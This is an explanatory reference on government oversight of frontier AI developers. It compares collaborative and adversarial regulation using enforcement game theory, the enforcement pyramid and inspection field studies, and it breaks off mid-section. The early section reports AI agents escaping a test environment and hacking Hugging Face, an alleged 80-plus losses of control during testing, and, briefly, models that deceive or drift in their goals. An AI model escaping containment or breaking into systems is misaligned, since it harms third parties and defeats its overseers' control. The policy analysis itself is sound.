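# Industry-Government Collaboration and Adversarial Regulation in Frontier AI Safety

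## Two ways for government to deal with frontier AI developers

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a brief from a Georgetown University research center, defines them as models with capabilities "comparable to or slightly beyond the current cutting-edge". A handful of developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build these models. Governments worry that a frontier model could help someone make a weapon or break into computer networks, or could do damage that nobody intended. To prevent this, a government can test models and draft standards together with the developers. Or it can regulate them without their cooperation, through rules made over their objection, demands for documents, fines and lawsuits. Most governments do some of both.

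Suppose a regulator suspects that a company's unreleased model is dangerous. The company has the test results and logs, and its engineers know which results are odd, while the regulator knows little beyond what the company has published. The regulator can ask for access, promise confidentiality and help look for the problem. It may then see a great deal, though mostly what the company chooses to show. It can instead issue a subpoena, but the company's lawyers will decide how narrowly to read it, and the engineers may stop talking to the regulator.

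Something close to this happened in 2026. In July, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step) running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California sued in November. The state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted it. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, yet answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI disputes this account. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), its spokesperson said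 every major lab has found the problem and described the company's dealings with the state as constructive.

Within days of the suit, OpenAI announced that four outside evaluators would get "deep access" to its labs. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, this includes source code, training data, unfinished versions of models and conversations with the engineers. If the state's account is right, the evaluators will see far more than the state has obtained through its subpoenas. But OpenAI invited them, and the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) notes that the companies can limit such evaluators' access and do without their evaluations.

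### What the terms mean

Collaborative regulation is oversight in which government and companies share information and work out rules or tests together, whether or not the result is legally binding. Adversarial regulation is oversight in which government keeps its distance from companies, presumes that their interests conflict with its own, and relies on imposed rules, compelled disclosure, penalties and litigation. Officials can regulate this way without being hostile, as a polite tax auditor does.

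Adversarial regulation is broader than "adversarial legalism", a phrase from the political scientist Robert Kagan. In The Regulatory Review's *Regulation in a Litigious State*, Kagan defines adversarial legalism as making policy, carrying it out or settling disputes through legal contests dominated by the parties and their lawyers. He contrasts it with the more hierarchical, judge-led style of continental Europe. An inspector who fines a factory for every technical violation is also adversarial, even without going to court. People can easily overestimate how much conflict there is. In The Regulatory Review's *Robert A. Kagan*, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese recalls checking court records and finding that about 80% of US Environmental Protection Agency rules were never challenged in court, whereas experts had long believed that interest groups challenged 80% of them.

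Under self-regulation, a company writes its own safety rules and checks its own compliance, without state involvement. Narayanan and colleagues use OpenAI's 2023 statement on frontier risk as their industry example. In it, OpenAI assigned much of the work to internal teams, including one for aligning very advanced AI with human intentions, which it has since disbanded. They place "Zero Trust AI Governance", a proposal published the same year by the AI Now Institute and two other advocacy groups, at the opposite extreme. The proposal is named after a cybersecurity practice in which a network constantly verifies every user and trusts none by default. It would require developers to prove that they comply with the rules, both before and after release, and to give outside auditors full access to data.

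Regulatory capture means that regulation comes to serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. The economist George Stigler, whom *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) credits with formalizing the theory, thought that industries normally acquire regulation and run it mainly for their own benefit. Capture is the standard objection to collaboration, but groups other than developers might also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points to lawyers, doctors, universities and media companies, which all have incomes to protect from AI and reasons to pressure a central regulator.

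### The public bodies involved

The main federal tester in the United States is a small center in the Commerce Department. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name most of the literature uses. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Britain's AI Security Institute, which grew out of the first international AI safety summit in 2023, tests what the most advanced models can do and how people might misuse them. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

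California's frontier AI law, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report serious incidents, and the state's attorney general can sue under older consumer protection and nuisance laws, as in the OpenAI case. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline and requires developers to register with the state. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) finds that neither statute provides for any independent check on what developers report.

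### Binding or not, together or apart

Whether a duty is legally binding is a separate question from whether the government and the company work on it jointly or at arm's length, and all four combinations exist. Arguments about AI policy often confuse the two. People who want to "work with industry" often mean that there should be no law, and people who want "real regulation" often assume that the government has to impose it on companies.

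| | Working together | At arm's length |
|---|---|---|
| **Legally binding** | EU duties for general-purpose models, which developers can meet by following a code of practice they helped to write | California's suit against OpenAI, which seeks a court order and penalties |
| **Not legally binding** | Testing by Britain's AI Security Institute before release, with access that developers grant | The White House accord of September 2026, which developers signed while the administration considered making it law |

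The top-left cell tends to be left out of the debate, although it has a long history. The scholars Kelemen and Bignami both studied whether American litigiousness was spreading to Europe, and reached different conclusions. Bignami concluded that European data privacy rules had come to rely on agency enforcement together with private-sector cooperation, a style she named "cooperative legalism". The United States has its own versions. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) cites the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which applies an industry-written code to parts of the financial industry under a federal agency's oversight.

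The bottom-right cell is harder to classify. Six companies signed the accord, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). No statute required them to sign, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the same terms binding regulation, so signing was not voluntary in the ordinary sense. The accord has since moved toward the left of the table. On December 3, officials and the signatories met to agree on dates, including a deadline of December 31, 2026 for each company to hire an external auditor, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

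A purer case of pressure without law involved the British testers. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) reports that the Trump administration asked developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, not to give Britain's institute new models before release, then dropped the request in October 2026. Although it was only a request, it shows how vulnerable the arrangements in the bottom row are, because a developer that shares its models by choice can stop when someone more powerful asks.

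### What is particular about frontier AI

Frontier AI has fewer important firms than most industries. The government can meet with all the signatories of its accord at once, which makes collaboration easier. An adversarial regulator would benefit too, because it could station inspectors at every developer, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at nuclear plants. But collaboration can exclude smaller companies. The White House called in the largest companies to discuss testing rules in August 2026, and those left out resented it, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. A month later, the administration had still not published the voluntary testing framework it had finalized, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *Law Proofing the Future* lists three conditions that make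 regulatory capture more likely, all of which are present in frontier AI: concentrated resources, rapid innovation, and an industry that knows more than its regulator. Strict rules don't automatically solve the problem, because high compliance costs can drive out companies too small to pay them.

Collaboration mostly has the advantage in speed. A statute that names particular tests will be out of date within a few model generations, whereas a standing group of companies and officials can keep revising a standard. Brookings compares this to mobile phone standards, which moved from 1G to 5G as the technology did. But a flexible approach requires someone to exercise judgment, usually the developer. Kwon and Casper observe that models used inside a company change continuously, with no release date to trigger a new assessment. EU rules do require one when a model's capabilities change materially,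 but the developer decides what counts as material.

Government also lacks expertise. CAISI is allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. In April 2026 its director was hired and fired within days, the successor resigned a few months later, and by November the center had stopped publishing its research. An agency in that condition needs developers' help to understand what it is examining, and is badly placed to notice when they mislead it. An adversarial approach doesn't avoid the problem, because investigators have to know roughly what exists before they can demand it. Kwon and Casper call the problem circular because oversight needs information that only oversight could compel. A federal bill they examine would let officials request code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but the officials would first have to know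 which company to ask. Hiring more experts would improve either approach and is probably uncontroversial.

The possible harm from frontier AI is severe, which favors binding rules and checks in advance. A fine can't undo a catastrophe, and the threat of a fine is a much weaker deterrent if the damage exceeds everything the company owns. But the harm is also uncertain, and this favors government and developers working together, because nobody yet knows which tests predict which harms. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the problem is a lack of understanding more than a lack of access, because researchers with full access to frontier models still struggle to correct deception and drifting goals. This limits what compelled disclosure can achieve, since developers can't disclose what they don't know.

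Competition between companies is a reason for binding rules, but it doesn't settle who should write them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) explains that a careless developer gains time on its rivals, but if it causes a disaster, the public backlash hits the whole industry, so most of the damage falls on competitors. Each developer will therefore take less care than would be best for the industry as a whole. Careful developers have a selfish reason to welcome a shared minimum standard, provided that it binds careless ones too.

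Rivalry between countries pushes governments to regulate lightly, because they fear that slowing their own developers would hand the lead to others. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* rejects this reasoning and argues that early rules can bring strategic advantage. Kagan calls the general claim that safety regulation holds back growth "a political slogan rather than a demonstrated phenomenon", although he is writing about American environmental and safety rules, not a technological race with China. Rivalry also leads governments to make decisions in secret. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that the administration was framing model safety as a national security matter that called for discretion and secrecy. Secrecy may make companies more willing to confide in officials, but it leaves the public less able to judge the result.

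### The case for each, and how to judge between them

One argument for collaboration is that developers hold nearly all the information about their models and will share more of it with a collaborator than with a prosecutor. Kagan and the political scientist Eugene Bardach found in their study of American inspectors that punishing every formal violation can breed resistance, because managers come to see the government as unreasonable. Litigation is also slow, and if a court takes three years to rule on a model, the model will be obsolete by then. *Governance at a Crossroads* (Carvão, Ancheva et al., 2025) proposes a form of collaboration in which government and industry set standards jointly and a market of auditors, rather than the companies themselves, checks compliance. The paper draws on interviews with technology executives and members of Congress and on 150 AI bills.

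The argument for adversarial regulation is that a developer profits from releasing a model but bears only part of any harm, so it has the most reason to withhold the facts a regulator most needs. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025), examined seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found that regimes with weak leadership, requirements, verification or enforcement got less compliance and left more gaps. Of the four options it rated for AI, government-enforced standards scored high on both security and likely compliance. Self-regulation with voluntary collaboration scored low on both, but better on limiting the burden on industry. These ratings are expert judgments, and they cover only the protection of models from theft and misuse, which is one part of safety. Even Kagan, who wants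 as little litigation as possible, calls it essential when a company is persistently or seriously noncompliant.

Much of the disagreement is about whether a developer will tell the truth when doing so would prevent a product launch. Regulators elsewhere have tried to combine the two approaches by starting with persuasion and using penalties if it fails, an arrangement known as the enforcement pyramid.

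All these arrangements should be judged by how much they reduce the chance of serious harm, weighed against their drawbacks. The drawbacks include delayed products, small firms priced out of the market, and more power for officials. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) warns that a strong regulator could use safety reporting as cover for surveillance, or retaliate against developers that fall out of political favor. Signed agreements and fines don't count as successes by themselves. A lawsuit has failed if it ends in a record penalty but leaves the test environment as leaky as before, and so has a friendly testing agreement whose results never delay a release.

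## When cooperation with a regulator holds and when it is exploited

If a regulator trusts a company, both can avoid a good deal of expense, but the company may exploit that trust. The political scientist John Scholz used game theory in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (1984) to work out when a self-interested company would still cooperate. He found that it will if it cares enough about its future dealings with the regulator, and if the regulator punishes cheating promptly and forgives a company that stops.

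### A single encounter

In Scholz's game, a firm and a pollution agency each choose without knowing the other's choice. The firm complies in good faith or evades. The agency either enforces flexibly, overlooking technical violations and accepting cheaper methods that work, or enforces every rule strictly. The table shows the annual cut in pollution, which the agency wants to maximize, and the firm's annual cost, which the firm wants to minimize.

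| | Agency is flexible | Agency is strict |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm complies** | 100 tons; $2 million | 125 tons; $4 million |
| **Firm evades** | 50 tons; $1 million | 75 tons; $3 million |

Two of these outcomes come from California cases that Scholz investigated, although his figures are rough estimates. In one district, a firm changed its production process and cut hydrocarbon emissions by more than the legally required scrubber would have, at much lower cost. In another, the firm fought the agency throughout. It eventually installed the smallest scrubber the law allowed and ran it inefficiently. Its yearly costs, including litigation, fines and delayed modernization, probably exceeded $3 million.

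The other two outcomes are hypothetical, but Scholz reports that they worried both sides in the first district. The firm might exaggerate how much pollution it had prevented. Or the agency might let the firm pay for its new process and then insist on the scrubber as well. So the firm sent formal letters about its progress, and the agency would discuss them only unofficially, by phone.

Suppose the two sides meet only once. If the agency is flexible, evading costs the firm $1 million and complying costs it $2 million. If the agency is strict, evading costs the firm $3 million and complying costs it $4 million. Evading is cheaper either way. The agency gains 25 tons by being strict, whatever the firm does. They therefore end up in a legal battle, with 75 tons and a $3 million bill, although both would have preferred 100 tons and $2 million. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

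### Repeated encounters

A firm and its regulator usually meet again, so the agency can base its next move on the firm's last one. The simplest way to do this is tit-for-tat, in which the agency starts out flexible, becomes strict in any period after the firm evades the rules, and returns to flexibility once the firm complies. In computer tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, tit-for-tat consistently did better than the other strategies submitted by game theorists. A firm that keeps cheating can exploit the agency only once, and a firm that reforms soon gets lenient treatment again.

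Whether the firm complies depends on how much it cares about the future. Let w be the weight it puts on a dollar next period relative to a dollar now. This weight combines financial discounting with the chance that the firm will deal with the agency again, so a firm that expects never to do so has a w of 0.

A firm that always complies pays $2 million every period. In today's terms, in millions of dollars, that comes to

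2 + 2w + 2w² + … = 2/(1 − w).

A firm that always evades pays $1 million in the first period, and then $3 million in every later one because the agency has turned strict:

1 + 3w + 3w² + … = 1 + 3w/(1 − w).

Complying costs the firm no more than not complying if 2/(1 − w) ≤ 1 + 3w/(1 − w). Multiplying both sides by (1 − w) gives 2 ≤ 1 + 2w, so **the firm does at least as well by complying if w is at least 1/2**.

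The firm could also evade every other period, paying $1 million and $4 million in turn. With these payoffs the threshold is again 1/2. Axelrod had proved that if neither constant evasion nor alternation beats cooperation against a tit-for-tat player, no other strategy does. A firm that has already cheated faces the same threshold when it decides whether to accept one period at $4 million to get back to $2 million. Scholz estimated that the average industrial corporation had a w of about 0.8, so all but the most hard-pressed firms should cooperate.

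The threshold depends on what a firm gets in return for cooperating. In Scholz's second example, about workplace safety, the threshold is 0.67. It falls to 0.23 if the agency lets cooperative firms use methods that are 10% cheaper. But it can rise to 0.92 if the agency gets better at finding problems in cooperative firms but not in evasive ones, because light supervision was part of the reward for cooperating. A government that examines only the AI models that developers volunteer risks raising the threshold in the same way.

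### Cheating that the agency may miss

In the model so far, the agency always knows by the end of each period what the firm did. Scholz recognized that this was unrealistic and treated uncertainty as a longer wait between rounds. If the agency needs two years instead of one to find out, a w of 0.8 falls to 0.64, and cooperation becomes harder to sustain.

Another approach is to give cheating a fixed chance of detection. The calculation that follows is this reference's own extension of the game and isn't in Scholz's article. Let q be the chance per period that the agency detects cheating, and suppose that after detection it is strict forever. The firm plans to evade until caught, at an expected total cost of C. It pays $1 million now. Next period, with probability q, it begins paying $3 million in perpetuity. Otherwise it is back where it started:

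C = 1 + w[q × 3/(1 − w) + (1 − q)C].

Solving for C and comparing it with 2/(1 − w), the cost of constant compliance, shows that **compliance is worthwhile if w is at least 1/(1 + q)**.

If the agency is certain to catch a cheat, the threshold is still 0.5. If it has a one-in-four chance each period, the threshold is 0.8, and Scholz's average corporation no longer has a reason to prefer compliance. If the chance is one in ten, the threshold is about 0.91, and that corporation cheats.

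Ordinary tit-for-tat is more lenient than permanent punishment and deters cheating less well here. If the agency forgives a firm after one period of good behavior, the same kind of calculation gives a threshold for w of 1/(2q). Since w can't exceed 1, no firm would find compliance cheaper when q, the chance of detection, is below one-half, no matter how patient it is. It could cheat until caught, behave for one period and start again. The agency could refuse to forgive, but Scholz points out that a permanently blacklisted firm has no reason to reform.

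A heavier penalty can make up for poor detection. In this game, punishment costs the firm $1 million a year more than cooperation. If the difference were $10 million, the threshold would return to 0.5 even if the agency caught only one cheat in ten. This is the usual argument for very large fines, but it works only if the firm believes the agency would impose them.

### The enforcement pyramid

The criminologist John Braithwaite, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, reached a similar policy from different assumptions. Scholz assumed that firms care only about money, whereas Braithwaite, who had interviewed executives and watched inspectors at work, thought that most companies obey the law most of the time simply because it is the law. Scholz quotes a rough estimate by Chester Bowles, who had worked at the US wartime Office of Price Administration, that about 20% of firms will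 comply with any rule, 5% will never comply, and the other 75% will comply provided that the threat to punish the 5% is convincing. These figures are only an administrator's impression, but they show why punishing a few firms might matter to the rest.

Braithwaite's theory has six postulates:

- Companies have mixed motives. Some comply only when it pays, and the same executive may think about profit in one setting and about legal duty in another.
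- If regulators rely entirely on persuasion, companies will exploit them whenever profit is the motive.
- If regulators rely mostly on punishment, they lose the goodwill of people who were trying to act responsibly.
- Punishment is expensive and persuasion is cheap. A highly punitive mining inspectorate, he writes, "will spend more time in court than in mines".
- Punishment teaches an industry to resist. Companies look for loopholes, the state writes narrower rules to close them, and inspectors end up citing simple, visible violations while missing the underlying problems.
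- Where technology changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up, regulators have to rely heavily on persuasion.

In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) use Braithwaite's fieldwork to argue that executives care about more than money. Nursing homes often agreed to costly improvements even where inspectors never prosecuted anyone. An economist might reply that executives always describe themselves as responsible, and Ayres and Braithwaite admit that executives' actions quite often didn't match their words. But they object to dismissing all such evidence, because then nothing could refute the claim that executives care only about money.

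If the postulates are right, a regulator should start with persuasion and get tougher only when persuasion fails. Braithwaite pictured this as an **enforcement pyramid**. Persuasion is at the wide base, where most regulatory activity should take place. Above it come a warning letter, a civil penalty, criminal prosecution, suspension of the company's license and finally revocation. The regulator moves up while the company resists and back down when the company reforms. A second pyramid applies to whole industries. Self-regulation is at the base. Next comes enforced self-regulation, in which companies write their own rules and the state ratifies and enforces them, followed by direct government rules with automatic punishment.

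Braithwaite added the middle steps because a single drastic sanction is seldom credible. Some agencies' only effective power is to withdraw a license. Taking a television station off the air is so extreme that the agency can do it only for the most extraordinary offense, and the station knows this, so "cooperate or else" has little force. Scholz (1997), in *Enforcement Policy and Corporate Misconduct*, gives another reason for intermediate penalties. A company and an agency sometimes mistake each other's honest errors for cheating, and they can repair the relationship more quickly if the first response is a small fine.

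Braithwaite also thought that regulators can speak softly only if they have a range of lesser sanctions and a very severe one in reserve at the top of the pyramid. Scholz agrees that the biggest credible threat determines how much an agency can get from all the firms that cooperate with it. In *Smart regulation*, Gunningham and Sinclair (2017) give an example from the sociologist Joseph Rees's work on nuclear power. After a near meltdown at an American plant, the industry set up its own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It is among the most effective schemes of its kind, yet some plants ignored its advice and pressure from their peers. After five years of frustration, the institute turned to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could close a plant.

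The more systematic evidence is weaker than this. Braithwaite and his colleagues sorted 96 Australian agencies by how they enforced the law. One group, which he named the "Benign Big Guns", had enormous powers, such as the Reserve Bank's power to take over banks, and hardly ever used them. Braithwaite offers the pattern as a basis for speculation and says that the data can't show how effective the agencies were. Another difficulty is that the group included the Australian Broadcasting Tribunal, whose power to shut down a station by revoking its license is very close to the one he considers too drastic to be credible. Counting sanctions can't show whether an agency that never uses its biggest sanction has frightened everyone into compliance or frightened nobody.

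### Criticisms of the pyramid

In *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, Mascini (2013) observes that regulators have found the pyramid's gradual escalation hard to put into practice. He suggests that the pyramid became popular partly because it gave inspectors a theoretical justification for the professional autonomy they wanted, and gave scholars a practical way to improve regulation without reopening political arguments about capitalism. Meanwhile, he argues, the literature neglected the questions about regulating capitalist economies that had been central for Ayres and Braithwaite.

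In *Relational republican regulation*, Braithwaite (2013) accepted several criticisms from the same journal issue, including that his and Ayres's later writing said too little about their republican aim of reducing domination. He describes the heart of the theory as making regulation more "relational when it counts". A summary on his website goes further and ranks flexible listening above the pyramid. The legal scholar Colin Scott, who had criticized the theory for focusing too much on the state, has since decided that he misread it.

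These replies answer the charge that the theory is a mechanical ladder, but they don't answer Mascini's practical point. And if the right response always depends on listening and context, an outsider can't easily tell when an official should have escalated and didn't.

Gezelius (2019), in *Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement*, calls for a "Hippocratic principle" of regulation and argues that tit-for-tat is most likely to succeed where the law corresponds to ordinary morality. People have to support what the law requires, accept the authority of those who made it, and believe that those it treats as guilty did something wrong. Otherwise, a penalty that the inspector considers a fair response to cheating may seem unjust to everyone else, and they may resist it. For example, engineers who agree that developers should report dangerous incidents might still resent a fine for a late report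 about an incident that hurt nobody.

Scholz's model gives a partial answer because it doesn't require firms to approve of the law. A company that thinks a rule is foolish will still comply if w is high enough and the agency can catch violations. But Gezelius notes that empirical research has mostly refuted, or at least strongly modified, accounts of compliance based only on costs and rewards. His own thesis is a hypothesis built from earlier theory and ethnographic studies, so it doesn't settle how much moral agreement a regulator needs.

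### Do the assumptions hold for frontier AI?

**Repeat play.** Frontier AI looks promising in this respect because a handful of companies release new models often and deal with the same few governments. In figures Scholz cites, the US federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, had 1,515 sites per inspector and a reputation for strictness, while California's milk and dairy inspectors had 63 sites each and a reputation for cooperation. A government could easily assign several inspectors to each frontier developer. But the government side is unstable. After the turmoil at the American testing center, a developer has little reason to invest in a relationship with the center.

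**Detectable cheating.** A regulator's ability to detect cheating is much more doubtful. It can check what a released model does, but it depends on the developer for information about internal tests. The chance of detection could therefore be low enough that a forgiving regulator encourages cheating. Whistleblowers and outside evaluators would make detection more likely.

Some failures are oversights rather than cheating. Scholz points out that busy managers overlook risks they would have wanted to avoid. If California's account of the Hugging Face attack is right, OpenAI's failure to notice it was an oversight of this kind. The threat of punishment may make a company look harder for such problems, but the company can't report what it hasn't noticed. An inspector who knows what has gone wrong at other developers might help more, which is a good argument for cooperating even with a selfish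 company.

**Credible sanctions.** A regulator that relies on access granted by developers, as Britain's AI Security Institute does, can try persuasion but has few penalties to use if persuasion fails. At the other extreme, a government could try to shut down a leading developer's models. That threat is hard to believe because a shutdown would hurt customers who had done nothing wrong, just as taking a television station off the air would hurt its viewers. The useful sanctions are probably in between, such as a fine that grows with each missed report, or a delay to one release.

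Braithwaite criticizes Scholz's model for implicitly assuming that the regulator and the company are equally powerful. Frontier developers have far more expertise than the agencies that test their models, and they may have political allies. In Scholz's model, if leniency brings a pollution agency political support that it values more than 25 tons of pollution, the agency does best to be lenient whatever the firm does, so the firm can evade every time. Scholz calls this the enforcement equivalent of capture. Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy is to bring in public interest groups as a third player, though advocacy groups can also push an agency to be strict even with firms that cooperate.

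### A decisive lead, and a harm that happens once

Cooperation becomes fragile if a developer expects to be beyond the regulator's reach soon. It might believe that its next system will give it so large a lead, or make it so important to the government, that nobody will dare to punish it. In Scholz's terms, this lowers the chance of another round, and therefore w.

A developer that discounts money like Scholz's average corporation gives next year a weight of 0.8 if it is certain to still be answerable to the regulator. If the regulator always detects cheating, the developer should comply as long as that weight is at least 0.5 after allowing for doubt, which means it must see at least a 63% chance of being answerable next year (0.8 × 0.63 is about 0.5). If the regulator catches only one cheat in four each year, the minimum weight rises to 0.8, so any doubt about being answerable next year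 tips the developer toward cheating.

The temptation to cheat may also be much larger than in the pollution example. Suppose the developer gains nine times as much from one year of cheating as it loses in each later year of punishment. Even with certain detection and permanent punishment, w would have to be at least 0.9 for the developer to comply. Cooperation is also harder to sustain if both sides know when the regulator will lose its power. The developer has no reason to comply in the final period, so the regulator has a reason to crack down before then, and this weakens the developer's reason to comply in the periods before that.

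Most leads aren't decisive in this sense. A company six months ahead of its rivals still has to answer to courts, investors and customers, and one that expects to sell models for decades has a lot to lose by lying to a regulator. But a developer's incentive depends on what it believes about its own lead, and several developers could each expect to win even though at most one of them is right. Companies that are losing are also a concern. Scholz reports that firms falling behind their peers were the most likely to break the law, and that firms close to bankruptcy care little about future rewards.

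Even with a patient developer, tit-for-tat is a problem if the first offense could cause a catastrophe, because a tough response would come too late. In the pollution example, an agency that is cheated once loses 50 tons of reductions and gets tough the next year. Gunningham and Sinclair generally favor escalation, but they rule it out where there is a serious risk of imminent irreversible loss or catastrophic damage. They also think that a regulator with only one chance to influence a company may be justified in intervening strongly from the start. The nuclear institute spent five years on persuasion, which would cover many generations of AI models.

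This conflicts with Braithwaite's sixth postulate, which favors persuasion in industries where technology changes faster than the rules. Frontier AI fits both descriptions, since it changes quickly and some of its possible harms are irreversible. One way to reconcile the two is to treat decisions differently depending on whether their harm can be reversed. Scholz lists reversibility among the criteria for deciding how much public oversight an activity needs. He also notes that companies usually learn what an innovation is worth long before anyone knows what damage it might do, and he mentions premarket drug approval as one policy response. For AI, a government could require approval before the few irreversible steps, such as publishing the weights of a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. It could leave correctable failures, such as late reports and incomplete documentation,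 to the pyramid.

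## Field studies of inspections, penalties and voluntary programmes

In Scholz's game, a company complies if it expects the regulator to catch and punish cheating. Braithwaite added that the way officials treat a company also affects whether it complies. Economists and management scholars have tested parts of both ideas on thousands of factories and other workplaces, though not on AI developers.

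Simply comparing inspected companies with uninspected ones gives misleading results. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, often sends an inspector because a worker has complained or died, so inspected workplaces look more dangerous than the rest. Comparing the same workplace before and after a visit tends to make inspections look more effective than they are, because an unusually bad year is usually followed by a better one, with or without an inspector. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that even the usual statistical corrections can leave highly inaccurate estimates. The most trustworthy studies use cases in which the companies the regulator dealt with were selected at random, or nearly so.

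### What an inspection achieves

California randomly selects some workplaces for safety inspections. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not selected. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The study found no effect on jobs, wages, sales, credit ratings or the firms' survival. A study of this size could miss a small harm, but it would probably have detected the serious damage that critics of inspections predict.

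The main weakness for comparing regulatory styles is that the 9% combines several effects of an inspection. The inspector points out hazards the manager may not have known about, can cite the firm for violations, and reminds everyone that the agency exists.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat had a more disappointing result. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to double the inspection rate at a randomly selected group of plants, but compliance rose only slightly. The extra visits also had to be random, so officials couldn't direct them at the plants they suspected. The experiment covered 960 plants, half of them in the group with extra inspections (*Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"*, 2018).

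This was true even though the regulator can order a plant to close and have its water or electricity cut off. In one case, inspectors visited a plant in September 2008, and the regulator ordered it to close the following January. The plant installed pollution control equipment 16 days later. After two more inspections, the regulator issued a second closure order in May. The plant then modified its production process, and the regulator withdrew the order in June. Such pressure was unusual. At plants in the control group, the regulator chose to take no further action about 83% of the time.

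Duflo and colleagues think the extra visits achieved little because they went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose which plants to visit, it inspected half of them less than once a year, but might visit the ones it expected to be dirtiest ten times a year. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose. In the researchers' simulations, inspections the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That figure depends on a model fitted to the experiment, so it's less certain than the finding that extra random visits did little. They also concluded that the regulator had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

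The results of the two experiments are compatible. The California study measured the effect of a random inspection on workplaces that might otherwise have had none, while the Gujarat study added visits to what the regulator was already doing. A manager may well learn more from an inspector's first visit than from the third. Injuries also cost an employer money through workers' compensation, whereas most of the harm from chimney emissions falls on other people.

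### Punishment and publicity

The Gujarat experiment comes fairly close to isolating the effect of being watched. The officials who decided on penalties didn't know which plants were receiving extra visits, and Duflo and colleagues found that these officials treated both groups of plants alike when inspectors reported the same facts. The plants receiving extra visits therefore faced more scrutiny but no harsher response to a given violation. Near the end of the study, the researchers also sent some plants a letter reminding them of their legal obligations, which had no significant effect on pollution or compliance. But a form letter is a weak kind of persuasion, so this result doesn't show what a skilled inspector could achieve by talking to a plant manager.

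American evidence suggests that much of the effect of inspections comes from penalties. Johnson's draft *Regulation by Shaming* (2017) cites research by Shimshack and Ward on inspections by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). When an inspection ended in a fine, violations fell substantially across the state. When it didn't, they found no detectable effect. Shimshack and Ward attribute this to other companies learning from a fine that the regulator is serious. This evidence is weaker than a randomized experiment, because regulators choose whom to fine and may do so when they are getting tougher in other ways.

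Hanna and Oliva (2010), in *The Impact of Inspections on Plant-Level Air Emissions*, also doubt that monitoring with no financial consequences will necessarily reduce pollution. They cite education research in which much of the effect of monitoring programs came from the incentives attached to them. They add that a factory can cut its air emissions by moving the pollutants into wastewater or solid waste. An inspector who measures only the air would record this as an improvement.

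A regulator can also punish a company by publicizing its violations. In 2009, OSHA's headquarters told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever the penalties from an inspection exceeded a cutoff, which was $40,000 in most regions. The offices sent the releases to local newspapers and the trade press. OSHA didn't announce the cutoff, so employers had no reason to aim for a penalty just below it. A workplace fined $39,000 is therefore much like one fined $41,000, except that only the second gets the publicity. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) uses this difference to estimate how the press releases affected other workplaces nearby.

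The press releases had large effects on other workplaces, which improved their compliance and had fewer injuries. Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. OSHA and its state counterparts inspect less than 1% of American workplaces a year, so a tool that reaches uninspected firms is valuable. But the number of equivalent inspections depends heavily on how it is calculated, and Johnson's 2017 draft gave a conservative figure of 40 or more. The study also measures the effect of publicity only around the cutoff, where fines are moderate, so it doesn't show whether publicity about a far worse violation would do more.

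In the draft, Johnson also examined why employers responded. After a press release about a neighbor, workplaces improved substantially in areas with strong unions but not at all in areas with weak ones. Johnson interprets this as a sign that employers feared their own workers, who could use the news to demand safer conditions or higher pay. Strong-union areas differ from weak-union areas in other ways, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence for the main result. If this interpretation is right, publicity works only when somebody with power over the company reads the news and cares. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the research, the decline of unions and local newspapers might make the policy less effective.

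### Joining a voluntary program

The American chemical industry's trade association created Responsible Care in 1989, a program in which companies promised to do better but nobody punished those that didn't. A few years earlier, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the public had come to distrust chemical companies in general. Members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

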